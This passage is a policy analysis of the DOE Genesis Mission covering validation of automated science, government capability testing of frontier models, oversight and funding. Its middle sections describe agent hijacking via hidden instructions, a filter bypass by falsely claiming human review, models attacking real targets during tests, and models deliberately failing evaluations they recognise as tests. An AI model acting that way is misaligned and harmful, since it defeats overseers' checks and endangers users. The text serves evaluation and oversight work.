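Hernandez told MeriTalk that AI produces so much output that people are becoming the bottleneck in verifying it. One response is to let machines also run the experiments. In Google's post on the $40 million commitment, Steven Spurgeon, a scientist at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, says Gemini cut the time to calibrate a microscope there from over 90 minutes to about 13, and the manual steps for focusing an image from as many as 50 to two. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory helps lead OPAL, a network of four laboratories that will combine robots and data analysis for biology.

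For some questions, an automated measurement is better than a reviewer. If an AI model predicts that a metal sample will swell by 1%, measuring the sample tests the prediction better than asking a metallurgist, and a robot can take measurements overnight.

But someone has to know that the measurement is right. Suppose an AI system focuses the microscope and counts the voids in the metal, but overlooks the smallest ones. The experiment will then agree with a model that predicts too little swelling. A person who knows the instrument might also measure the sample's density, which would expose the missing voids. The *Trustworthy Autonomous Science* roadmap traces past failures in autonomous laboratories to people treating a pipeline's output as a discovery without verifying it independently. It concludes that such laboratories need checks from the start, not that they are a bad idea.

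Reviewers also decide questions that measuring the sample cannot answer, such as whether a proposed experiment is safe. People should continue to do these reviews, and they should also review any result that will change a reactor's design or operating limits.

For the large remainder, people can review a random sample. Suppose an automated laboratory accepts 10,000 routine results and a scientist needs 15 minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 2,500 hours, while checking 299 at random would take about 75. If all 299 are right, the laboratory can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the 10,000 are wrong. This claim depends on the scientist's ability to spot errors, so whoever runs the review should secretly include a few known mistakes and see whether the scientist finds them.

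That ability comes from practice. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), which discusses the future of Los Alamos, argues that laboratories should preserve apprenticeships in which young scientists work directly with instruments, models and failed analyses. A laboratory that automates its routine measurements should still have junior staff do some of them by hand. Otherwise, in ten years it may have nobody who can recognize when an automated measurement is wrong.

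## Testing models for dangerous capabilities with government help

A model can pass every scientific check and still help someone attack a power plant. Partners need a capability evaluation to find out whether it would, and neither a developer nor a government can easily run one alone. The developer has the model and can switch off its safeguards, but few of its staff can see classified information. Government weapons scientists know which details would help someone build a bomb, but they cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer lets them. Anthropic says it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) because of the secrecy around nuclear weapons.

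Two civilian bodies specialise in such tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Its UK counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Some of their tests measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, and others measure how easily an outsider can get round the safeguards. Partners usually need both results, because their decision to release a capable model may depend on how strong its safeguards are.

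### From access agreement to decision

Suppose a national laboratory and a developer have adapted a model to help design reactors, and they worry that it could also help someone attack a plant's control system. (The case and its figures are illustrative.)

These tests start with an access agreement that sets out which versions of the model the testers get, how long they have to test them, and who may read the results. The agreement should cover access to documents as well as the model. Anthropic gave government testers the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and live scores from its filters so that they could target likely weak points.

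The partners then need a threat question narrow enough to test, such as "Can someone with ordinary computing skills use the model to take over this type of control system?" rather than "Could the model help with a cyber attack?" Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* recommends that CAISI start from the worst outcomes, work out which capabilities would lead to them, and only then write tests. In biology, this would put pandemics first. Dozens of tests for lesser harms would be hard to pay for and could distract from the worst ones.

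The laboratory's engineers write 40 test tasks for a simulated control system. Testers first try the tasks with only a search engine, which gives a baseline. Any improvement when they also have the model is called uplift. Before anyone sees a result, the partners agree that the model, with safeguards on, may raise the number of completed tasks by at most two.

The tests run on a closed machine at the laboratory, which keeps the tasks secret and stops the model from reaching a real plant. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models have attacked real people and organisations during AISI's tests. But secrecy makes failures harder to fix, because the developer's engineers may not have the clearance to see the tasks. The laboratory should therefore write an unclassified description of each failure.

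| What the testers use | Tasks completed out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Search engine only | 4 |
| Model with safeguards off | 14 |
| Model with safeguards on | 9 |
| Model with repaired safeguards, on 40 new tasks | 5 |

With safeguards on, testers using the model complete five more tasks than testers with only a search engine, so the model fails. The developer strengthens the filter that blocks dangerous requests. The retest uses new tasks because the developer may have tuned the filter to the old ones. Testers with only a search engine again complete four tasks, and those using the repaired model complete one more, so it passes.

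The partners still have to decide what to do with the model. The repair changed the filter but not the model's abilities, so anyone who copied the weights would get all the help measured in the second row of the table. The partners could reasonably let the project's scientists use the model through the laboratory's gateway but refuse to publish its weights.

### A biology test at Los Alamos

OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced one of the earliest joint tests in July 2024. In earlier written exercises, the laboratory's researchers had found that GPT-4 gave "mild uplift" towards creating a biological threat (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024). Written answers are a poor measure of whether someone could do the laboratory work, so OpenAI planned to watch experts and novices carry out harmless procedures with help from GPT-4o, including its vision and voice features (OpenAI,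 2024).

The study that followed was smaller and used a different model. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025). OpenAI supplied the models and explained how they worked, while Los Alamos designed the experiment and paid for it from its own research funds, according to the laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025).

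Five participants, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet. The other five had only the internet. Over three days, each had to insert a gene for proinsulin, the precursor to insulin, into *E. coli* and get the bacteria to make the protein. Three of the five with o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Five of the six failures came on the second day, when participants had to grow the bacteria to the right density and trigger protein production.

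This is weak evidence that o1 helped. If o1 had made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, there would still have been a 26% chance that at least three of them were in the o1 group. A study would need about 23 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in success rates as large as 20% versus 60%. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which made the groups harder to compare.

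Romero-Severson and colleagues say the pilot was too small for statistical significance. They argue that such studies should not aim for it because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that researchers learn more by recording where each person gets stuck. The pilot supports part of this argument. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have, which a pass rate alone would not have revealed. But a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how large the effect is, and a pilot with ten people is too small to measure that. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that a larger trial with models from mid-2025 found a smaller effect than many experts had predicted.

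The Los Alamos work took 17 months from announcement to publication, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by then. Laboratory trials are too slow to run before every release. They are better suited to checking, every year or two, whether faster written tests still predict what people can do in a laboratory.

### A filter for questions about nuclear weapons

Anthropic's work with NNSA produced a safeguard as well as a test. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA kept the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic.

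Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds of these from NNSA's examples and ran them through the classifier. NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

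In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%. Since every error was a missed weapons prompt, nearly three-quarters of the test prompts must have been about weapons. Real conversations are almost all harmless, so false alarms matter much more in practice. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 real conversations about nuclear topics are worrying. The classifier would probably catch nine or ten of them. If it also flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and 99% of its warnings would be wrong.

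The test was too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. Ruling it out would take 299 harmless prompts without a mistake, by the same calculation partners can use for scientific validation, and only about a quarter of the "hundreds" of prompts were harmless. The score may also overstate the classifier's accuracy because Anthropic used artificial prompts both to train and test it, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

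The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A later step, which summarises flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier works well in real use but does not give its detection or false-alarm rate there.

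Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the project security theatre. She argues that a model contains only information from its training data, so if Claude was never trained on nuclear secrets, it has none for a classifier to protect. Her argument fairly challenges the classifier's value on a public chatbot, and NNSA has not published the test results that might answer it. The argument is less convincing when a model can collect scattered public facts and explain them to a novice, and it fails when a research partnership trains a model on a national laboratory's restricted data. Partners who do that should test the model again afterwards, even if the original version passed.

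### Security flaws in OpenAI's products

CAISI and AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 mostly tested safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI studied ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and runs programs for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version in July.

The team found two security flaws that at first seemed useless because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with hidden instructions to the agent, a technique called agent hijacking. The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

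The attack required expertise in both ordinary software security and AI models. A team with only one of these might have dismissed the flaws as harmless, so a laboratory that connects an agent to its instruments should look for both.

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave it access to unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the internal reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would attack the safeguards, OpenAI would strengthen them, and AISI would try again. The testing produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI changed the product in response to some and retrained the filters in response to others.

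AISI concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end, testers needed sophisticated techniques to develop an attack that worked on any dangerous question, and they set off many warnings while developing it. If the banning system had been on, those warnings would probably have gotten a real attacker's account banned.

OpenAI wrote this account about its own products, so it is not an independent measure of how safe they became. But the specific repairs are good evidence that joint testing finds problems a company has missed. Government testers also found they could get past Anthropic's filters by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the conversation. A more elaborate attack led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of adding another patch.

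### CAISI's agreements and their limits

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first developers to agree to this kind of testing. Their agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release but did not require anyone to publish the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST does not say how many of these evaluations led a developer to change or delay a model,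 which would be a better measure of their value than the total.

CAISI has become a less dependable partner since then. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money, and both could happen.

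AISI has the larger budget but may be losing access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly going to withhold new models from it (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

A research partnership therefore shouldn't assume that CAISI or AISI will have tested its model. It can ask the developer for the results of any government test and name a national laboratory as its own tester. It could also use private evaluators, including those that developers allow to work inside their companies.

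### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which adds a separate route for testing models' cyber capabilities. Several agencies must build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, to measure how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence service, consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

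Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government also helps choose those partners. The order explicitly creates no licence or permit. It does not cover biology or nuclear weapons, so a model could fall below its threshold and still be dangerous in a chemistry laboratory.

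The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. As of 10 September, the White House had still not released the framework itself, which is unclassified, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Smaller developers and universities therefore cannot read the framework to find out whether it might affect their models.

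The Congressional Research Service notes that developers can decline to take part and that the order provides no new money. It also warns that a government store of sensitive model details would attract attackers. Developers may feel less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" implies. The administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that officials could use their role in choosing trusted partners against companies they were in conflict with, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

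### Who should set and apply the standard

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark has a flaw, no outside expert can notice it. The federation also criticises the lack of public criteria for trusted partners.

It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models and that the agencies make the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on developers for money. They would be less independent of the NSA, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the centres the federation has in mind. A DOE laboratory might therefore be a better choice, provided it isn't receiving free computing or models from the developer under test.

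Keeping test tasks secret has advantages. Published attack tasks could teach attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on them. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, learning the test instead of the skill. Scale built a 600-question chemistry benchmark with CAISI and kept its data away from the models, but still announced the subjects and average scores, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The NSA could likewise keep its tasks secret while publishing how many models it has assessed and how a developer can challenge a decision.

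The other argument is about speed. The median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 days in the first part of 2026, according to a tracker cited by R&D World (2026). A 30-day review takes up 61% of that gap, and the 90-day review in an earlier draft of the order would have outlasted it. Delay also hurts defenders. Mozilla used early access to Anthropic's Mythos model to fix 271 weaknesses in one version of Firefox, and a longer review would have left them open for longer.

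The federation accepts that an outside assessor would add time. To limit the delay, the assessor could check the benchmark itself once or twice a year and review only borderline models individually. Errors in the benchmark are the most important to catch because they would affect every later decision.

### What a passed test leaves open

A test may find no dangerous ability only because the testers did not find the right approach. Attackers have more time and can use tools developed after the test. A language model can also work with specialised biological models, as Hopkins notes, so testing it alone could miss what the two can do together.

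Safeguards can fail even at companies that work closely with government testers. In spring 2026, GAO secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators got usable information for planning an attack from each in less than 12 hours. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results described one point in time, and the same caution applies when a model passes a test.

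A model may also detect that it is being tested, perhaps because the task is unusually tidy or the files have artificial names. It might then behave more cautiously than it would in real use, or hide what it can do. Hopkins describes an extreme case in which a hostile state builds a model that gives "correct" answers when CAISI tests it but follows hidden instructions after release.

Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks when it tries, but recognises half of the runs as tests and deliberately fails them. It will score 30%. If the partners set their limit at 40%, the model passes. Running the test a thousand more times would not help, because it would only make the 30% estimate more precise.

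Testers can check whether a model is underperforming on purpose by comparing its results on tasks built from the project's real work with its results on obviously artificial ones. They can also read the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, although the written reasoning may leave out things that affect the answer. A third method is to train a copy of the model briefly on successful solutions. If its score jumps after a handful of examples, it probably had the skill already. None of these methods can prove that a model is showing its full ability, so the limits on what an agent can access should stay in place after it passes.

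## Overseeing the partnership

Tests and access limits protect a partnership only if someone independent can check whether the partners follow them. Oversight must also cover matters that no model test does, such as what a donor gets in return for its gift and which other research lost funding to pay for the programme.

### Companies with several roles

The companies that have promised the Genesis Mission $2.5 billion in kind can also join its Consortium, which has grown from about 40 organisations in July 2026 to around 70, according to FedScoop. As members, they can help shape the working group on validating models. CAISI, which is part of NIST, tests some of these companies' models. NIST also intends to join the Consortium, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE picks 67 early career scientists for $96M in awards* (2026), and would then be a member alongside companies whose models it tests.

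Letting companies help write tests and standards makes sense because the people who train frontier models know a great deal about how those models fail. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, would base them partly on industry best practice.

Gifts can influence a tester even if no one offers a bribe. Rif Saurous of METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers, because they want the developers to keep working with them (Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026)). A national laboratory that relies on a developer's donated tokens is in a similar position, since a damning test report could lead the developer to withhold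 next year's gift. Saurous did not claim that the pressure had changed any result.

Partners can use companies' expertise and still limit their influence by separating advice from judgement. A company's staff could propose tests and comment on drafts, but only people whose employers receive nothing from that company should set the pass mark and sign the result. An expert panel convened by California's governor suggested that state officials might assign auditors, so that AI companies no longer choose their own. DOE could likewise assign each test to one of its laboratories that takes no credits from the developer. This will become impossible if every laboratory accepts credits from every large developer, so DOE should keep at least one evaluation team that accepts no gifts and pay for its computing with public money.

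DOE should also publish a register of what each company has given, which working groups its staff sit on and which of its models the government has tested. Outsiders could then look for patterns themselves.

The auditors also need oversight. The FRONTIER Act, a bill summarised by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), would require large developers to have an independent audit every year. It would also have GAO report annually on whether the auditors remain independent of the industry, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

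### Losing a supplier

A project can lose its main model because the developer withdraws it, changes the terms or gets into a dispute with the government. Exit clauses help in the first two cases, but not when the government forbids a partnership that both partners want to continue.

This became a real danger in February 2026, when the Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed over the company's refusal to let its AI be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), dated the same day, names Anthropic among DOE's partners and quotes Gil as saying "everybody's invited".

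Anthropic challenged the government in court. By October the White House again counted the company among the Consortium's contributors, so the ban did not permanently exclude it from the Genesis Mission. Its return does not show how the dispute with the Defense Department ended or how much work laboratories lost in the meantime.

The government can reasonably argue that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations, and Anthropic that a company may refuse to sell its product for a use it considers dangerous. But a team using the model to choose reactor alloys can still lose access over a dispute it had no part in. When DOE has to exclude a supplier, it should therefore give unclassified research projects a fixed period to switch, perhaps 90 days, unless it can name a security threat that makes waiting dangerous.

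Safety rules could also interrupt the supply of AI models. The California panel recommended that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown of an AI system if its developer refuses to act. Developers may also choose to slow down. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A project should not promise results that depend on an unreleased model.

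The best protection against losing the main model is a second supplier's model that the team has already tried. Suppose, for illustration, that losing the main model would stop 12 people for 60 working days each, which would cost $720,000 at $1,000 per person per day. Keeping the second model ready takes 20 staff-days a year, or $20,000. If it would prevent the whole delay, it is worth keeping when the yearly chance of losing the main model is above 2.8%. If it would prevent only half the delay, the threshold is 5.6%. The real chance seems higher than either threshold, given that the president told agencies to drop a leading developer in the past year.

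Trying the second model means running the project's real work on it once or twice a year, recording where its answers differ from the first model's, and validating its predictions separately.

### Who gets access

Universities lead most of the Genesis Mission's projects, but laboratories and companies control most of the resources. One argument for this is that public money should go where it is most likely to produce results, and the laboratories have the instruments and experienced staff. But useful ideas may come from people the laboratories do not know. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, argues that future advances in AI may come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists as well as AI researchers (Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

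The published figures cannot show whether the Department of Energy (DOE) treats applicants fairly. DOE says that applications came from all 50 states, which shows wide interest but not equal chances. It has published who won, but a fair comparison also needs the number of applications from each type of institution. The table shows how much those numbers matter by pairing the real July award counts with two made-up sets of applications.

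| | Projects led | Applications, case A | Success rate, case A | Applications, case B | Success rate, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 4,200 | 4.0% | 2,800 | 6.0% |
| National laboratories | 87 | 500 | 17.4% | 1,900 | 4.6% |

Laboratories are more than four times as likely to win as universities in case A, but less likely in case B. DOE has the real numbers and could publish them without revealing anything about individual proposals. A large gap would not prove bias, because laboratories may write better proposals, but it would help DOE decide where to check for bias.

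Consortium members say they intend to contribute something, but a start-up has no supercomputer to share. DOE should accept expertise or a useful dataset as a full contribution and state publicly that larger contributions do not bring better access.

Donated credits could also help institutions that have no laboratory partner. DOE might, for example, ask companies to leave 15% of their credits unassigned and distribute them by lottery among applicants whose proposals pass a basic review. A lottery would waste some credits on weaker projects, but it would keep the credits from all going to institutions that already know the donors. California's panel suggested funding a public computing cloud through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The cloud's income would then depend on the amount of auditing, so it may not provide steady support for research that takes years.

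DOE's new graduate fellowship could widen access for students. The Vanguard USA reports that it will support about 100 doctoral students at first, each of whom will spend time at a DOE laboratory or user facility and with a company. Universities with few industrial contacts may struggle to arrange the company placements. DOE could solve this by keeping a common list of placements open to students at any participating university.

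### Whose budget pays

In spring 2026 the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion to set up several AI supercomputers under DOE's new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. The same budget would have cut funding for DOE's Office of Science by 13% from the year before, to $7.1 billion, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*. That cut of about $1.1 billion is nearly as much as the new supercomputers would cost. The budget also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by 55%, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion.

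Ramzanali welcomed the money for Genesis but worried that it came alongside such a large cut. The foundation told Liu that its work complements DOE's. That is true, and it is a reason not to cut the foundation, because DOE's work cannot replace work that complements it.

Many scientists want funding for both core research and national missions such as Genesis. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents researchers in universities, industry and national laboratories, has asked for at least $10 billion for the Office of Science in fiscal year 2028. Its top priority is core research in fields such as physics, but the largest increase it requests is $600 million for a group of national missions that includes Genesis, compared with $400 million for foundational research.

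Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request. The Senate committee's lower cap of about $468 million was still a draft in early December 2026. A stopgap law that expires on 11 December was funding DOE at the previous year's level. If lawmakers don't pass full-year funding by then, they will have to pass another stopgap or let funding lapse.

A separate controversy is whether DOE is diverting research funds that Congress has already provided to Genesis. Gil "pushed back" on reports that his office is doing so, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The public evidence does not settle the matter. DOE used its 2026 appropriations to launch many of the Mission's efforts, as Gil told FedScoop, but that could be proper, because Congress may have provided the money for purposes that include AI. DOE has also offered up to $400 million for foundational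 research in fiscal 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Opens $400M Office of Science Funding Call for FY 2027* (2026). The offer shows that DOE still funds core science, but core science could still have lost money.

The two sides may also be counting different things. Suppose a fusion programme has $100 million and spends $12 million of it on projects that DOE labels "Genesis". If the programme would have spent $8 million on AI for fusion anyway, Genesis took only $4 million from other research. A critic could report a diversion of $12 million, and an official could say that all the money still went to fusion. (These figures are illustrative.)

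DOE could resolve most of this argument by publishing a quarterly table showing which budget account each Genesis project draws on, what that account funded the year before, and which planned work DOE cancelled or postponed. The table should also cover the roughly 15 other federal agencies that have joined the Mission and together committed more than $5 billion, because the same questions apply to their money.

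Congress also needs an estimate of the Mission's total cost. Carl Coe, DOE's chief of staff, said in spring that the amount the department needed was hard to define and was "a bigger number than you can see". Some uncertainty is natural in a programme that Gil expects to last a decade, but lawmakers cannot judge what they would be giving up elsewhere without at least a low and a high estimate.

### Dangerous research outside federal rules

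Some research is "dual-use", meaning the same result can help or harm people. A model that predicts how mutations change a virus could help researchers design a vaccine, or help someone make the virus more dangerous.

Sokhansanj and Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI note that the Genesis Mission began while the main US biosecurity rules were incomplete. In May 2025, a separate executive order told the White House science office to revise its framework for screening synthetic DNA orders, replace a withdrawn 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens, and write a strategy for risky biological research that receives no federal money. By December 2025, the National Institutes of Health and the Agriculture Department had banned funding for gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous, but several of the other updates were unfinished. A team planning biological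 work should check whether the White House has issued them since.

Even a complete policy for federally funded research might not cover private work that builds on that research. For example, a start-up could take a model of viral proteins that a university trained with a Genesis award, then use investors' money to order DNA and run experiments. The physical danger would arise in those experiments. A company could also build its own combination of models, data and automated laboratories outside the federal system.

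Privately funded experiments can be as dangerous as publicly funded ones, though rules for private laboratories could slow useful medicine and would not bind scientists abroad. New legislation would be the most complete answer, but DOE can extend some oversight to private experiments now through its access terms. These could require anyone who uses a restricted Genesis model or dataset in biology to submit follow-on experiments to a named biosafety committee, whoever pays for them, and to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders.

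Access terms bind only people who accept them, so DOE could not enforce them on someone who downloads openly published weights. Any model that could help someone alter a pathogen should therefore have a biosafety review before it is published. For restricted models, the committee would consider what a particular scientist plans to do with the model, which a capability evaluation leaves out.

### Public decisions and responsibility for harm

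Outsiders can read the order that created the Genesis Mission, DOE's sample agreements and the list of winning projects, but they know much less about how the government decides that a frontier model is safe enough to use. The White House has withheld its framework for testing models under the June 2026 order. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes secret work with companies on safety measures and reports that lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

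For each restricted model it approves, a partnership should publish the responsible official's name, the kinds of risk testers examined, any conditions on use and the date of the next review. The tests themselves can stay secret, but knowing who made the decision would not help an attacker.

The partners also need to agree who pays if something goes wrong. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. The case could take years and may not answer the questions a joint project raises. If a developer's agent misreads a sensor, a university's software passes on the agent's command and a laboratory's magnet burns out, each partner could blame one of the others.

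The agreement should assign these responsibilities in advance. The laboratory could answer for the equipment and the permissions it gave the agent, the university for its software, and the developer for faults it knew about and did not disclose. If the project harms an outsider, that person should be able to claim against the lead organisation without first working out which partner was at fault. The lead organisation could then recover the money from whoever caused the harm. A small university cannot safely take on that role without insurance or a government guarantee, so DOE should settle this before making the award.

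Staff also need a safe way to report problems. California's panel recommended extending AI whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Covering contractors would matter a great deal in a similar federal scheme, because they employ nearly everyone at the national laboratories.

### Comparing the checks

The table compares the main checks that already exist or that companies and lawmakers have proposed.

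| Check | Who does the checking | What they can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general and GAO | Government auditors | Spending and project records | They can recommend changes but not stop a project |
| Congressional committees | Elected members and their staff | Whatever the agency provides or the committee can compel | Answers can arrive late |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Internal and outside auditors | Companies' safety measures | Companies take part voluntarily |
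| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Four outside organisations | Tools, models and staff that OpenAI approves | OpenAI sets the limits |
| Resident examiners (proposed) | Federal staff | Companies' facilities and models | Congress has not created them |

Inspectors general, the independent watchdogs inside federal agencies, are well placed to settle the argument about diverted funds. They can trace money through DOE's accounts, and DOE's sample agreements already give its inspector general access to project records. But they would have to borrow specialists to investigate a frontier model, because testing one takes different skills.

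Congress has more power but does not always get answers. On 1 October 2026 the senior Democrat on the House science committee complained that DOE's replies about ended awards were overdue (House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Demands Answers to Overdue Oversight Requests Regarding DOE Award Terminations*, 2026). As the minority party, Democrats could not normally force a reply, but they will control Congress from January 2027 and their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, says it "makes no sense" to take AI away from existing committees. For overseeing Genesis, a new AI committee would be less useful than regular hearings by the committees that already oversee DOE and control its budget.

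The White House Accord covers far more of the industry than any research agreement. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. The accord relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, but leaves room for later regulation. Companies can start voluntary audits without waiting for Congress, but they can also stop if they lose interest.

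Shortly before the Accord, more than a dozen advocacy groups objected to such voluntary commitments in a letter to the Senate, which ARI signed. They argued that the commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Brundage (2026), a paper on frontier AI auditing with contributors from many organisations, similarly finds that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

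OpenAI's embedded assessors are a test of how far a company will go voluntarily. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but the programme OpenAI announced in November is narrower, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation.

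OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to give them more access over time. One of its managers says the assessors already get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That access may be enough to check a specific claim about a model, but it is a poor way to discover problems that managers don't know about or would rather not discuss. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, one team saw a useful warning that others missed. An assessor would be more likely to find such a warning in staff messages than in a model test.

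Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger rules on 30 November. According to Common Dreams, he wants a law that would place evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies and let the government block unsafe models. An earlier draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress was more cautious. It would let the government halt a model only through a federal judge, and only if the model posed a foreseeable risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That threshold may suit a national regulator, but a laboratory should be able to stop an agent long before the risk is that large.

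*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, sets out the most ambitious of these checks. In the first of its three parts, NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a common hazard scale within six months. The scale would set levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and specify the safeguards required at each level. DOE already sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories this way, and biology laboratories have biosafety levels.

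Under the proposal, federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to facilities and models, and review safeguards during development. The proposal compares them to Pentagon staff who work in weapons factories. Companies that supply AI for high-risk military or intelligence work could face civil penalties if they knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented their systems.

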